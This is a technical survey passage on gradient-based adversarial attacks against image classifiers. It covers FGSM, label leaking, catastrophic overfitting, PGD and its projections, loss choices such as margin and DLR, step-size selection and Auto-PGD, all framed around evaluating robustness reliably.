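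The effect disappeared when training and testing used steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on ordinary images and 73.4% on adversarial images at ε = 8. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because these produce more varied perturbations.

Label leaking can be too small to show up in overall accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an MNIST network that Goodfellow had helped to train on FGSM images two years earlier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused many more errors than the leaks corrected, so accuracy under attack was still lower than ordinary accuracy.

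They advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM on the true label, and recommend using the network's own predicted label instead. This changes the attack only on images that the network already misclassifies, because for all other images the two labels are the same and so is the perturbation. The change can remove the suspicious result of higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, but it does not make the attack any stronger on images the network classifies correctly, which are the ones that count.

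A network can avoid label leaking and still not be robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained one network on least-likely-class steps, and it kept 74.5% accuracy against a single step of that kind at ε = 8 but only 3.0% against the iterated version.

### Networks that pass FGSM and fail PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained a simple residual network and a version ten times wider on CIFAR-10, each once on FGSM images and once on PGD images. They then attacked all four trained networks at a radius of 8/255. The PGD attack in these tests took 20 steps.

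| Network | Training images | No attack | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

PGD fooled the FGSM-trained wide network on every test image, even though that network had the best result in the FGSM column and looked almost perfectly robust there. The random first step, which had helped so much on ImageNet, did not expose the problem.

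Tramèr and colleagues explain how training can produce such a network. Training on FGSM images rewards a low loss at one point in the ball, the one selected by the gradient at the original image. The network can achieve this with a low loss everywhere in the ball, as the designer intends. But the loss surface can also curve near each training image so that the gradient there leads to a harmless point while much worse points lie elsewhere. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead the attacker to them.

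They found evidence for this in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. Its gradients were larger on average than those of a naturally trained Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss surface cannot explain why single steps failed. One gradient step caused only 26.6% error. Two gradient steps caused 58.3%, but a random step followed by one gradient step caused 64.8%, so for this network the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction.

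The change can happen suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 23 passes through the training data, accuracy under FGSM was close to accuracy under PGD, at 43.5% and 40.1%. Then FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7% and PGD accuracy fell to 0.0%. They also tracked the cosine between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. This cosine would be 1 if the loss were linear, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass.

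Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting because accuracy against FGSM jumps on test images as well, which means the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

A much smaller experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion gives some support to the link with curvature. They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, and found that one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. They could not trace the effect to particular filters in deep networks, so the mechanism there is less certain.

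FGSM training does not always end this way. Reducing the training step from 8/255 to 7/255 and stopping early gave a network with about 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. So you cannot tell whether a network is robust from the training method alone. You cannot tell from its FGSM accuracy either, since the ResNet-18's was twice as high after it had lost all of its robustness.

### How to read an FGSM-only evaluation

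Low accuracy under FGSM, as under any attack, shows that a model is not robust. High accuracy could mean that the model is robust, that it was trained only on ordinary images and its loss is too curved for a single step to work, or that training has made its gradient a poor guide for the attack. If accuracy is higher than on the original images, the test is faulty, because the attacker could have done better by leaving the images unchanged.

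Mądry and colleagues call evaluations with FGSM alone "not fully reliable", but their table justifies the stronger conclusion that a claim of robustness based only on FGSM has almost no support. Papernot and colleagues warn that a good score may reflect a weak implementation of an attack, and they built their software library to give everyone the same tested code. Yet their example of how to report a result gives 97.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 and mentions no other attack. Standard code protects against bugs, but even a correct implementation of FGSM takes only one step. An evaluator with a high FGSM score needs to run an iterated attack at the same radius before drawing any conclusion from the score.

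## Repeating the step and projecting back: BIM and PGD

FGSM computes one gradient and relies on it for the whole radius. The natural improvement is to take a shorter step, recompute the gradient at the new point and continue from there. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this attack for the l∞ norm and called it the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts with x′ equal to the original image x and repeats

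x′ ← Clip( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)) )

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces x′. The step size is α, and Clip moves any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0–255 scale with α = 1, so each step changed every pixel value by one level. They took ε + 4 steps or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer. At ε = 8 that makes ten steps, two more than a pixel value needs to reach its limit if it always moves the same way. Moving from one limit to the other takes sixteen steps, so a pixel value that starts in the wrong direction may not reach the opposite limit within ten.

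### The algorithm

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same loop as BIM, but usually starts from a random point. For an image x with label y, the attacker chooses a norm, a radius ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ from the ball of radius ε, and clip x + δ to the pixel range.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point: g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y).
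3. Take the steepest step of size α: δ ← δ + α · s(g), where s(g) is sign(g) for l∞ and g/‖g‖₂ for l2.
4. Project onto the ball: δ ← Π(δ), the nearest perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
5. Clip to the pixel range: δ_i ← min(1, max(0, x_i + δ_i)) − x_i for every i.
6. Classify x + δ. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded and can stop. Otherwise, save δ if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Go back to step 2 until the run has used T steps. For a restart, go back to step 1.

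The ball stays centred on the original image throughout, so the random start doesn't use up any of the radius. (The update formula that Mądry and colleagues print has the gradient at x instead of at the current point. Taken literally, it would repeat the FGSM direction at every step.)

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that the l∞ version differs from the textbook projected gradient method, which adds a multiple of the raw gradient. Taking the sign is equivalent to giving each pixel its own step size, α/|g_i|. Mądry and colleagues use the sign because α is easier to choose when it is the change per pixel per step, whatever the scale of the gradient. The step is still in a direction that increases the loss, because each pixel either moves in the direction of its own gradient component or, if it is already at its limit, stays where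 it is. A long step can overshoot a peak, however, and end at a lower loss.

Step 6 matters for the same reason. The loss can fall from one step to the next, so the last point of a run may be worse than an earlier one. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) does not check for success during the run. An evaluator who classifies only the final point can miss an adversarial example that appeared earlier in the run.

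With restarts, the attack succeeds on an image if any run makes the model misclassify it. For example, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives each image three runs of 20 steps and keeps the worst result for the model. Averaging accuracy over the runs would instead measure accuracy against a typical run, which can be much higher.

### Projection in each norm

Under l∞, the projection cuts each value back to the limit separately:

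δ_i ← max(−ε, min(ε, δ_i))

If ε is 0.10 and a step leads to (0.14, −0.06), the projection gives (0.10, −0.06). The pixel range also limits each value separately, so steps 4 and 5 together give the exact nearest point that satisfies both constraints.

Under l2, the projection leaves a perturbation inside the ball alone and shrinks a longer one to length ε without changing its direction:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

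For example, (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so a radius of 0.25 halves it to (0.15, 0.20). Clipping afterwards always gives a permitted image, but not necessarily the nearest one. If the first pixel is already white, clipping removes its change and leaves (0, 0.20), while the nearest permitted point is (0, 0.25). The change is then a fifth shorter than the radius allows, although later steps can recover part of the difference.

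Projection onto the l1 ball subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. Rescaling would also bring the perturbation into the ball, but not to the nearest point. With a radius of 0.5, the perturbation (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.1, 0), because λ = 0.3 leaves a total of exactly 0.5. Finding λ generally means sorting the changes by size, which takes time that grows as d log d for d pixel values. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein proved that exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range takes time of the same order, so speed is not a reason to use the cruder method of projecting onto the ball and then clipping.

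The steepest l1 step is also awkward because, if the pixel range is ignored, it changes only one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so progress is very slow. Croce and Hein derived the steepest step that respects the range. It pushes the value with the largest gradient to its minimum or maximum, then does the same to the next largest, and so on until the radius is used up. For random pixel values and the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12, this step changes at least about 24 values on average. That is still slow for an attack with a limited number of steps, so their own l1 attack starts by changing a fifth of all values at once and narrows the selection as it goes.

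### What BIM lacks

BIM has no random start, so it follows the same path for a given image every time, and rerunning it doesn't help if that path ends at a poor point. PGD with a random start can take a different path on each run.

BIM and PGD are otherwise so similar that some researchers call both PGD. In the CleverHans library, Papernot and colleagues make the random start an on/off option of PGD, and Doldo and colleagues call the version that starts from zero perturbation the simplest form of PGD. So if a paper reports "PGD accuracy" without mentioning the start or the number of restarts, the attack may have been BIM.

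Tramèr and colleagues added their random first step to escape the sharp curvature that single-step training can create in the loss near an image. A random start helps PGD for the same reason, but it can also help when the loss is smooth.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with only two pixels, and let a and b be the changes to them. Each must stay within ±0.10. Suppose the loss rises by

gain = a + b − 15ab

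and the label flips once the gain is above 0.10. Brightening either pixel alone raises the loss, but brightening both is partly self-defeating because of the last term. The gradient is (1 − 15b, 1 − 15a), so the best direction for each pixel depends on the other one. Let α be 0.04.

| Attack | Points visited | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.05 |
| PGD from the centre | (0.04, 0.04), (0.08, 0.08), (0.04, 0.04), … | 0.056, 0.064, 0.056, … |
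| PGD from (0.07, −0.02) | (0.10, −0.06), (0.10, −0.10) | 0.13, 0.15 |

FGSM uses the gradient at the centre, (1, 1), and goes straight to the corner. It overshoots and gains less than PGD does after a single short step.

PGD started from the centre, which is BIM, does slightly better but then alternates between two points for as long as it runs. At (0.04, 0.04) the gradient is (0.4, 0.4), so both pixels go up. At (0.08, 0.08) the gradient is (−0.2, −0.2), so both go back down.

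The third attack starts where the two pixels differ. The gradient there is (1.3, −0.05), so the step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, reaching (0.11, −0.06). Projection then reduces the first change to 0.10. The label has already flipped, with a gain of 0.13. One more step reaches (0.10, −0.10), where the gain is 0.15, the highest in the square.

It is tempting to blame the step size for the failure from the centre. Rewriting the gain shows that this is wrong:

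gain = 1/15 − 15(a − 1/15)(b − 1/15)

The gain can exceed 1/15, or about 0.067, only if one pixel is above 1/15 and the other is below it. An attack from the centre always changes both pixels equally, so it can't reach such a point, however short its steps. At best it approaches (1/15, 1/15), which is a saddle point. The loss rises in some directions from there and falls in others, but the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show which directions raise the loss.

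Almost any asymmetry lets the attack escape. With the same step size, a start drawn uniformly from the square flips the label about 81% of the time, and three independent starts all fail less than 1% of the time. A real network lacks this exact symmetry, but its loss can still have flat regions and poor local maxima that trap the attack from some starts and not others.

### Why climbing the loss could fail

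An attack that follows the gradient can stop at a low peak of the loss or stall on a plateau while adversarial examples exist elsewhere in the ball, and no general theorem rules this out. Following the gradient with suitable steps leads to the highest point of a concave function, which has a single dome and no separate peaks, but a deep network's loss is far from concave as a function of the image.

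Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, showed how a nearly flat score can hinder gradient attacks on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The score in their models is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training examples, and a larger parameter γ makes the bumps narrower. They trained two such models on the same toy data with two features, and both had 100% test accuracy. With γ = 100, attacks from two chosen points went straight to the decision boundary. With γ = 10,000, attacks from the same points either moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps to reach it. The narrow bumps leave wide areas between the classes where the score is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero.

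Han and Rubinstein found the same pattern on handwritten digits and spam, where a small decrease in γ could sharply raise the attack's success rate. They present a large γ as a way to make the classifier more secure, but their experiments support a weaker claim because they only tested whether a gradient attack succeeds within 30 steps. A flat score stops the attack from finding the boundary but doesn't move the boundary further away, an effect called gradient masking.

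### What 100,000 random starts found

To test how serious this problem is for neural networks, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l∞ ball and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both naturally and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses formed a tight cluster with no extreme outliers. In plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose at about the same rate across runs and levelled off after a few steps.

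The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is a Euclidean distance of about 1.4, nearly three times the usual l2 radius. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The two-pixel example is a simpler case, with equally high peaks at (0.10, −0.10) and (−0.10, 0.10), but its gain falls to zero between them.

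Some of the perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there would predict that they lower the loss. PGD therefore does more than refine the FGSM answer, and it finds adversarial examples that no single gradient step from the original image would reach.

These results explain why a non-concave loss hinders the attack less than it might seem to. The attacker needs only one misclassified point in the ball, which need not be the highest peak, and if most peaks are about equally high, nearly any starting point will work. Against naturally trained networks, the attack often doesn't need to reach a peak. Doldo and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network, ResNet-50, at ε = 4/255 with steps of 1/255, and the median image was misclassified after three steps. If the attack starts from the original image, three such steps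 change each pixel value by at most 3/255, which is below the limit. Durgule recorded whole PGD runs on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and found that most images were misclassified after the first step.

Ten images is a small sample, and even 100,000 starts cover very little of a ball with 784 or 3,072 dimensions. That many starts would very probably find any peak that can be reached from more than about 0.003% of starting points, but they could easily miss a higher peak reached from fewer. Mądry and colleagues say explicitly that their experiment does not rule out such a peak.

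### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this evidence that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only first derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly higher peaks than PGD. If the conjecture is right, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. They compare this to modern cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against attackers with limited computing power. Almost all practical optimisation in machine learning is first-order, so such a guarantee would cover most attacks anyone is likely to run.

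The paper also supports the conjecture with several attacks on its own adversarially trained networks. The MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack and at least 92.7% under every white-box attack other than standard PGD. But the strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts, while the iterated alternatives used 40 steps and one run. With 40 steps and one run, standard PGD left accuracy at 93.2%, and a version of PGD that aimed for particular wrong labels left it at 92.7%. The alternatives were also not fully independent of PGD, because the paper used PGD to optimise the loss function borrowed from Carlini and Wagner. The results are consistent with the conjecture but are not a demanding test of it.

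Attack runs that reach similar losses can still produce different labels. Increasing the number of 100-step runs from one to 20 lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. For an image close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted label.

### Adversarial examples that PGD misses

On small networks, researchers can check PGD against the exact answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote the attack as an optimisation problem with a yes/no variable for each rectified linear unit, recording whether the unit passes its input through or outputs zero. Given enough time, a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The method is feasible because most units cannot switch between these two states within a small ball. In one MNIST network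 at ε = 0.1, only about 121 of 4,804 units could switch for a typical image.

The table gives error rates for four MNIST networks with this architecture, each trained to be provably robust at the radius shown. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the images that the network classifies correctly and an attacker could break, but that PGD failed to break.

| ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Breakable images PGD missed |
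|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD underestimates the error rate by about a quarter of a percentage point at the smallest radius and by nearly ten points at the largest. On a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, PGD found an error rate of 48.23%, but the true rate was at least 49.84%. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was much more likely to miss an image if its nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the ball.

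An exact solver is not a first-order attack, so these results do not refute the conjecture. But they show that PGD misses some peaks, and that these are common enough to matter for networks trained to be robust.

A second problem is that the tight clusters of final losses depend on how the network was trained. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied two defences that take little compute. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On an MNIST network trained with logit pairing, they ran PGD 10,000 times on single images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss.

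At ε = 0.3, a single default run of PGD left the logit-squeezing network with 70.6% accuracy. A single run with more and larger steps left 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts with those same settings left 5.0%. An ordinary MNIST network fell to 0.0% in one default run, as did an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 16/255. Restarts therefore add little against a naturally trained network, but they can greatly lower measured accuracy when a defence has made the loss surface more irregular.

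The conjecture also takes the loss function as given. Under it, PGD maximizes a particular loss about as well as any rival can, but a different loss might make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein compared several fixed-step versions of PGD with Auto-PGD, another first-order attack, on 43 defended models. Auto-PGD beat the best of these versions on most of the models, but it lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the most reliable version, so the conjecture more or less holds. Replacing cross-entropy with a different loss lowered average accuracy by more than five points.

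The choice of loss can matter for naturally trained networks too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues ran BIM on Inception v3 at ε = 16, raising the loss for the correct label, and accuracy fell to 25.9%. With the same step size and number of steps, their attack towards the least likely class reduced it to 0.7%.

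## Choosing the loss, the step size and when to stop

Changing only the attack's loss reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 25.9% to 0.7%. A poor choice of loss can therefore make an undefended network look partly robust, and in the worst case it leaves the attack with no gradient to follow.

### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in the form that standard software computes:

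∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

Every coefficient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, because p_y approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0. Ordinary training increases this confidence because the loss on a correctly classified image never reaches zero and keeps falling as the correct logit grows relative to the others.

Rounding makes a tiny gradient a problem for an l∞ attack, even though the attack uses only the gradient's signs and would be unaffected in exact arithmetic. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit is 20 ahead of each of the other nine. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, and the correct class's probability, p_y, falls short of 1 by about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Single precision, the usual number format, keeps only about seven significant digits, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient's term for the correct logit,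 which is proportional to 1 − p_y, becomes zero. The attack still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the correct one.

Above a lead of about 104, the probabilities of the wrong classes are too small for the format to hold. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD stays where it started. (Half precision, which saves time and memory, reaches this point at a lead of about 17.)

Dividing all the logits by 10 before the softmax restores the gradient signal without changing any predicted label. The correct class's lead shrinks from 20 to 2, and the coefficients become −0.55 for the correct class and 0.061 for each wrong one.

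Croce and Hein tested this remedy on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Just dividing the logits by a constant made accuracy under attack much lower. In a larger comparison, they attacked this network with cross-entropy in seven ways, using different step sizes and update rules, and all seven left exactly 78.94% accuracy, against 81.30% on the original images. The identical results are another sign of the same problem, because with a zero gradient the step size cannot matter and five restarts only try five random points. A different loss brought accuracy down to about 40%.

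Defensive distillation probably owed much of its early success to vanishing cross-entropy gradients. It trains a network on logits divided by a constant and then removes the division, so the top logit's lead over the others is far larger at test time than during training, and the gradient shrinks toward zero. Carlini and Wagner broke the defense with attacks that work on the logits directly.

### The margin loss

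The loss that Croce and Hein take from Carlini and Wagner is the gap between the strongest wrong logit and the correct one:

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin loss z_j − z_y, where y is the true class and j is the wrong class with the highest logit, has gradient ∇ₓz_j − ∇ₓz_y. Both coefficients have size 1 however confident the model is, so softmax saturation doesn't shrink them toward zero.

The margin loss also matches the attacker's goal because it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong (ties aside). Cross-entropy can be fairly high even when the predicted label is correct. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original. The last column follows from the logits in the paper.

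| Version | Probability of correct class | Probability of strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | −0.40 |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | 0.50 |

The first version has the higher cross-entropy, but the classifier still labels it correctly. The probability lost by the correct class was spread over many other classes, and none of them overtook it. An attack that compares versions by cross-entropy would keep the first and discard the second, which is misclassified, unless it also checks the predicted labels.

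To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues looked for images that another attack broke but PGD with cross-entropy did not. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Carlini and Wagner's attack, adapted to a fixed radius, broke 190 such images. PGD had reached a higher cross-entropy on these images than Carlini and Wagner's attack, by 0.105 on average. Across their tests, this kind of failure affected about 1.5–3% of images.

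But the margin loss also fails on some images. On an adversarially trained ResNet-34, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both broke the same 54.71% of the test images. PGD alone broke another 1.84%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack alone broke another 1.57%. Neither is clearly stronger. Running both and counting an image as broken if either succeeds gives a lower accuracy than running only one.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

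Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the margin loss by the same constant. Under l∞ this is usually harmless, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still hide the gradient. They therefore divide the margin by another difference of logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here π1 and π3 are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes neither this difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss nor the predicted label. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

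The toy cat picture, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, has a DLR loss of −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) ≈ −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 10, to 40, 20 and 10, leaves the DLR loss unchanged but reduces the cross-entropy from 0.17 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Because of the denominator, an attack can also increase the DLR loss by lowering the third-largest logit. If that logit falls from 1 to −2, the loss rises from −0.67 to −0.33, but the dog logit is no closer to overtaking the cat logit. This may be one reason the plain margin loss sometimes does better. However, in Croce and Hein's tests the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better, so they consider DLR the safer choice.

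Cross-entropy remains useful against classifiers with a random component. A barely misclassified image may be classified correctly on the next run, but raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake. In Croce and Hein's tests on randomised defences, cross-entropy was the best of the losses.

### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

The losses above follow whichever wrong class is strongest at the moment, and the attack may climb towards a class that it can never quite push into the lead. A targeted loss fixes the wrong class t in advance. For DLR, Croce and Hein use

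Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

They run the attack once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. That covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10 and nine out of 999 in ImageNet. An evaluator who only wants accuracy under attack counts any wrong label as a success, even if the run targeted a different class.

Targeted DLR reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The difference was 1.75 percentage points for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and more than 11 points for several other defences. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted one five times.

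Targeting a class t with ordinary cross-entropy also avoids the saturation problem. When the model is almost certain of the correct class y, the gradient of −log p_t is close to ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_t, the full difference between two logit gradients.

A targeted margin loss can also get stuck when two non-target classes alternate in the lead. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, ran Auto-PGD on a CIFAR-10 image to make the model label it as class 7. The loss compared class 7 only with the strongest other class. Whenever the attack lowered class 8's score, class 9 took the lead, and vice versa, so class 7 never reached the top. On one defence, 226 of 512 images had some radius at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

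Their remedy is to add up the gaps to every class that is ahead of the target:

MD = Σ_i max(0, z_i + c − z_t)

where c is a tiny constant that breaks ties. The attack minimises this sum and so pushes down all the leading classes together. With this loss, Auto-PGD found between 0.5% and 12.3% more targeted adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset and model. The problem matters less for measuring accuracy, because an image that alternates between two wrong labels is already misclassified.

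### How much the loss can change a result

The clearest case in Croce and Hein's evaluation is a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues. The network has 93.52% accuracy on ordinary images, and its designers had reported 31.4% under attack at 8/255. Auto-PGD gave these results at the same radius:

| Loss | Runs per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 89.48% |
| Cross-entropy | 5 | 85.58% |
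| DLR | 5 | 0.49% |
| Targeted DLR | 9, one per wrong class | 0.00% |

The network has almost no robustness at this radius, but attacks with cross-entropy make it look more robust than any successful defence in the same study. Four more runs with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by about four points, while changing the loss removed almost all the accuracy that was left. The better step-size method doesn't explain this drop, because plain PGD with the margin loss and a fixed step of ε/4 left accuracy at only 0.54%.

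Testing only with a cross-entropy attack can still make a network look more robust than it is. In *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a VGG-16 network trained to keep images away from its decision boundaries had 14.29% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 0% for an ordinary VGG-16. A network trained with a variant of the method scored higher in that test, but AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes targeted DLR, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

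The loss matters far less for most adversarially trained networks. Five runs of Auto-PGD left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.56% accuracy under cross-entropy and 46.03% under DLR, so cross-entropy gave the stronger attack. Targeted DLR was slightly stronger still, leaving 44.28%. An evaluator can't know beforehand which kind of network they have, which is the best argument for using more than one loss.

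Cinà and colleagues found a large gap on ImageNet between two implementations of Auto-PGD, which they connect with the loss. They compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, with a cap of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each one by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks had found, with 100% meaning that it matched the best known perturbation for every image. Under l∞, the original Auto-PGD code, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%, and a version in the AdvLib library, which used DLR, scored 97%. But the same two implementations had similar scores on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

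### A step that is too short

After a random start, a pixel value may have to cross its whole allowed interval, so T × α should be at least 2ε.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can appear weaker than FGSM when its steps are too small. An earlier version of that work got this result on tables of cybersecurity data because it used ten steps of 0.01, which can't move any value by more than 0.10, while FGSM goes straight to the edge of the ball whatever the radius. With ten steps of 0.05 or more, PGD was the stronger attack.

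The paper describes this as a peculiarity of normalised tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for images. The step size it recommends, α = ε/T, also seems too small, because a value that starts at the centre reaches the edge only if all T steps go in the same direction.

A step can be too small even when the attack seems to work. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) repeated a published attack that uses a physical patch to mislead a robot's control network. With the published step size, the robot still completed one task 18.5% of the time. A larger step, with everything else unchanged, cut this to 2.5%. The published step was about a fifth of the size at which the attack stopped improving.

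### Why a fixed step stalls or cycles

A long fixed step can instead overshoot the peak. Under l∞, each pixel value changes by exactly α at each step unless it hits a limit, so it can't settle on a peak that lies between two of its possible values. It jumps from one side to the other, as in the two-pixel example.

Doldo and colleagues found that such cycles are very common on images where PGD fails. Typically, the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the ball, so the gradient keeps pointing towards it while the projection returns the perturbation to the boundary. Some pixel values stay at their limits while others repeatedly overshoot and reverse. Most cycles were two steps long, though longer ones also appeared, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On one CIFAR-10 image, PGD took 845 steps to enter a cycle.

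If PGD starts from the original image with α = ε/4, each pixel value has only nine possible positions between −ε and ε (a few more if the pixel range cuts the interval short). The number of possible images is enormous but finite, and each one determines the next, so if PGD ran forever, it would eventually return to an earlier image and cycle through the same sequence.

A very short step avoids large jumps but doesn't solve the problem. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on networks trained to be robust, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the shortest step sizes, and those didn't reach a better final result.

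The best fixed step also depends on the model. These figures are for PGD with cross-entropy, with five runs of 100 steps:

| Defence | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |

For the first network, all reasonable step sizes give nearly the same accuracy, though the longest is slightly less effective. For the second, the longest step leaves less than a third of the accuracy that the other steps leave. A step of 2ε can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the attack resembles a random search partly guided by the gradient. Croce and Hein suggest that this works better when a defence has made the loss surface hard to climb in small steps.

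### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD starts with long steps to explore the ball and shortens them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of steps. Croce and Hein fixed everything else, and the attack works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of η = 2ε.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current image x_k and project it, which gives a provisional point u.
3. Add momentum. The new image is x_k + 0.75(u − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}), projected again. A quarter of the previous move carries over, which damps sudden reversals.
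4. Save the image if its loss is the highest so far.
5. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. After halving, go back to the saved image and continue from there.

The attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. The second condition catches cycles, in which half of the steps may raise the loss without ever reaching a new high.

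The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total steps, down to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 steps has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves the step size η at each of the first seven checkpoints, η falls from 2ε to ε/64. For ε = 8/255, this is a drop from 16 pixel levels to an eighth of a level.

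Auto-PGD sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total number of iterations, so a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first than in a short run but ends higher. A run stopped halfway is therefore a poor substitute for a complete run of half the length.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models. The fixed-step versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. They ran every attack five times, with 100 steps per run. For all three losses, the most reliable fixed-step version used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

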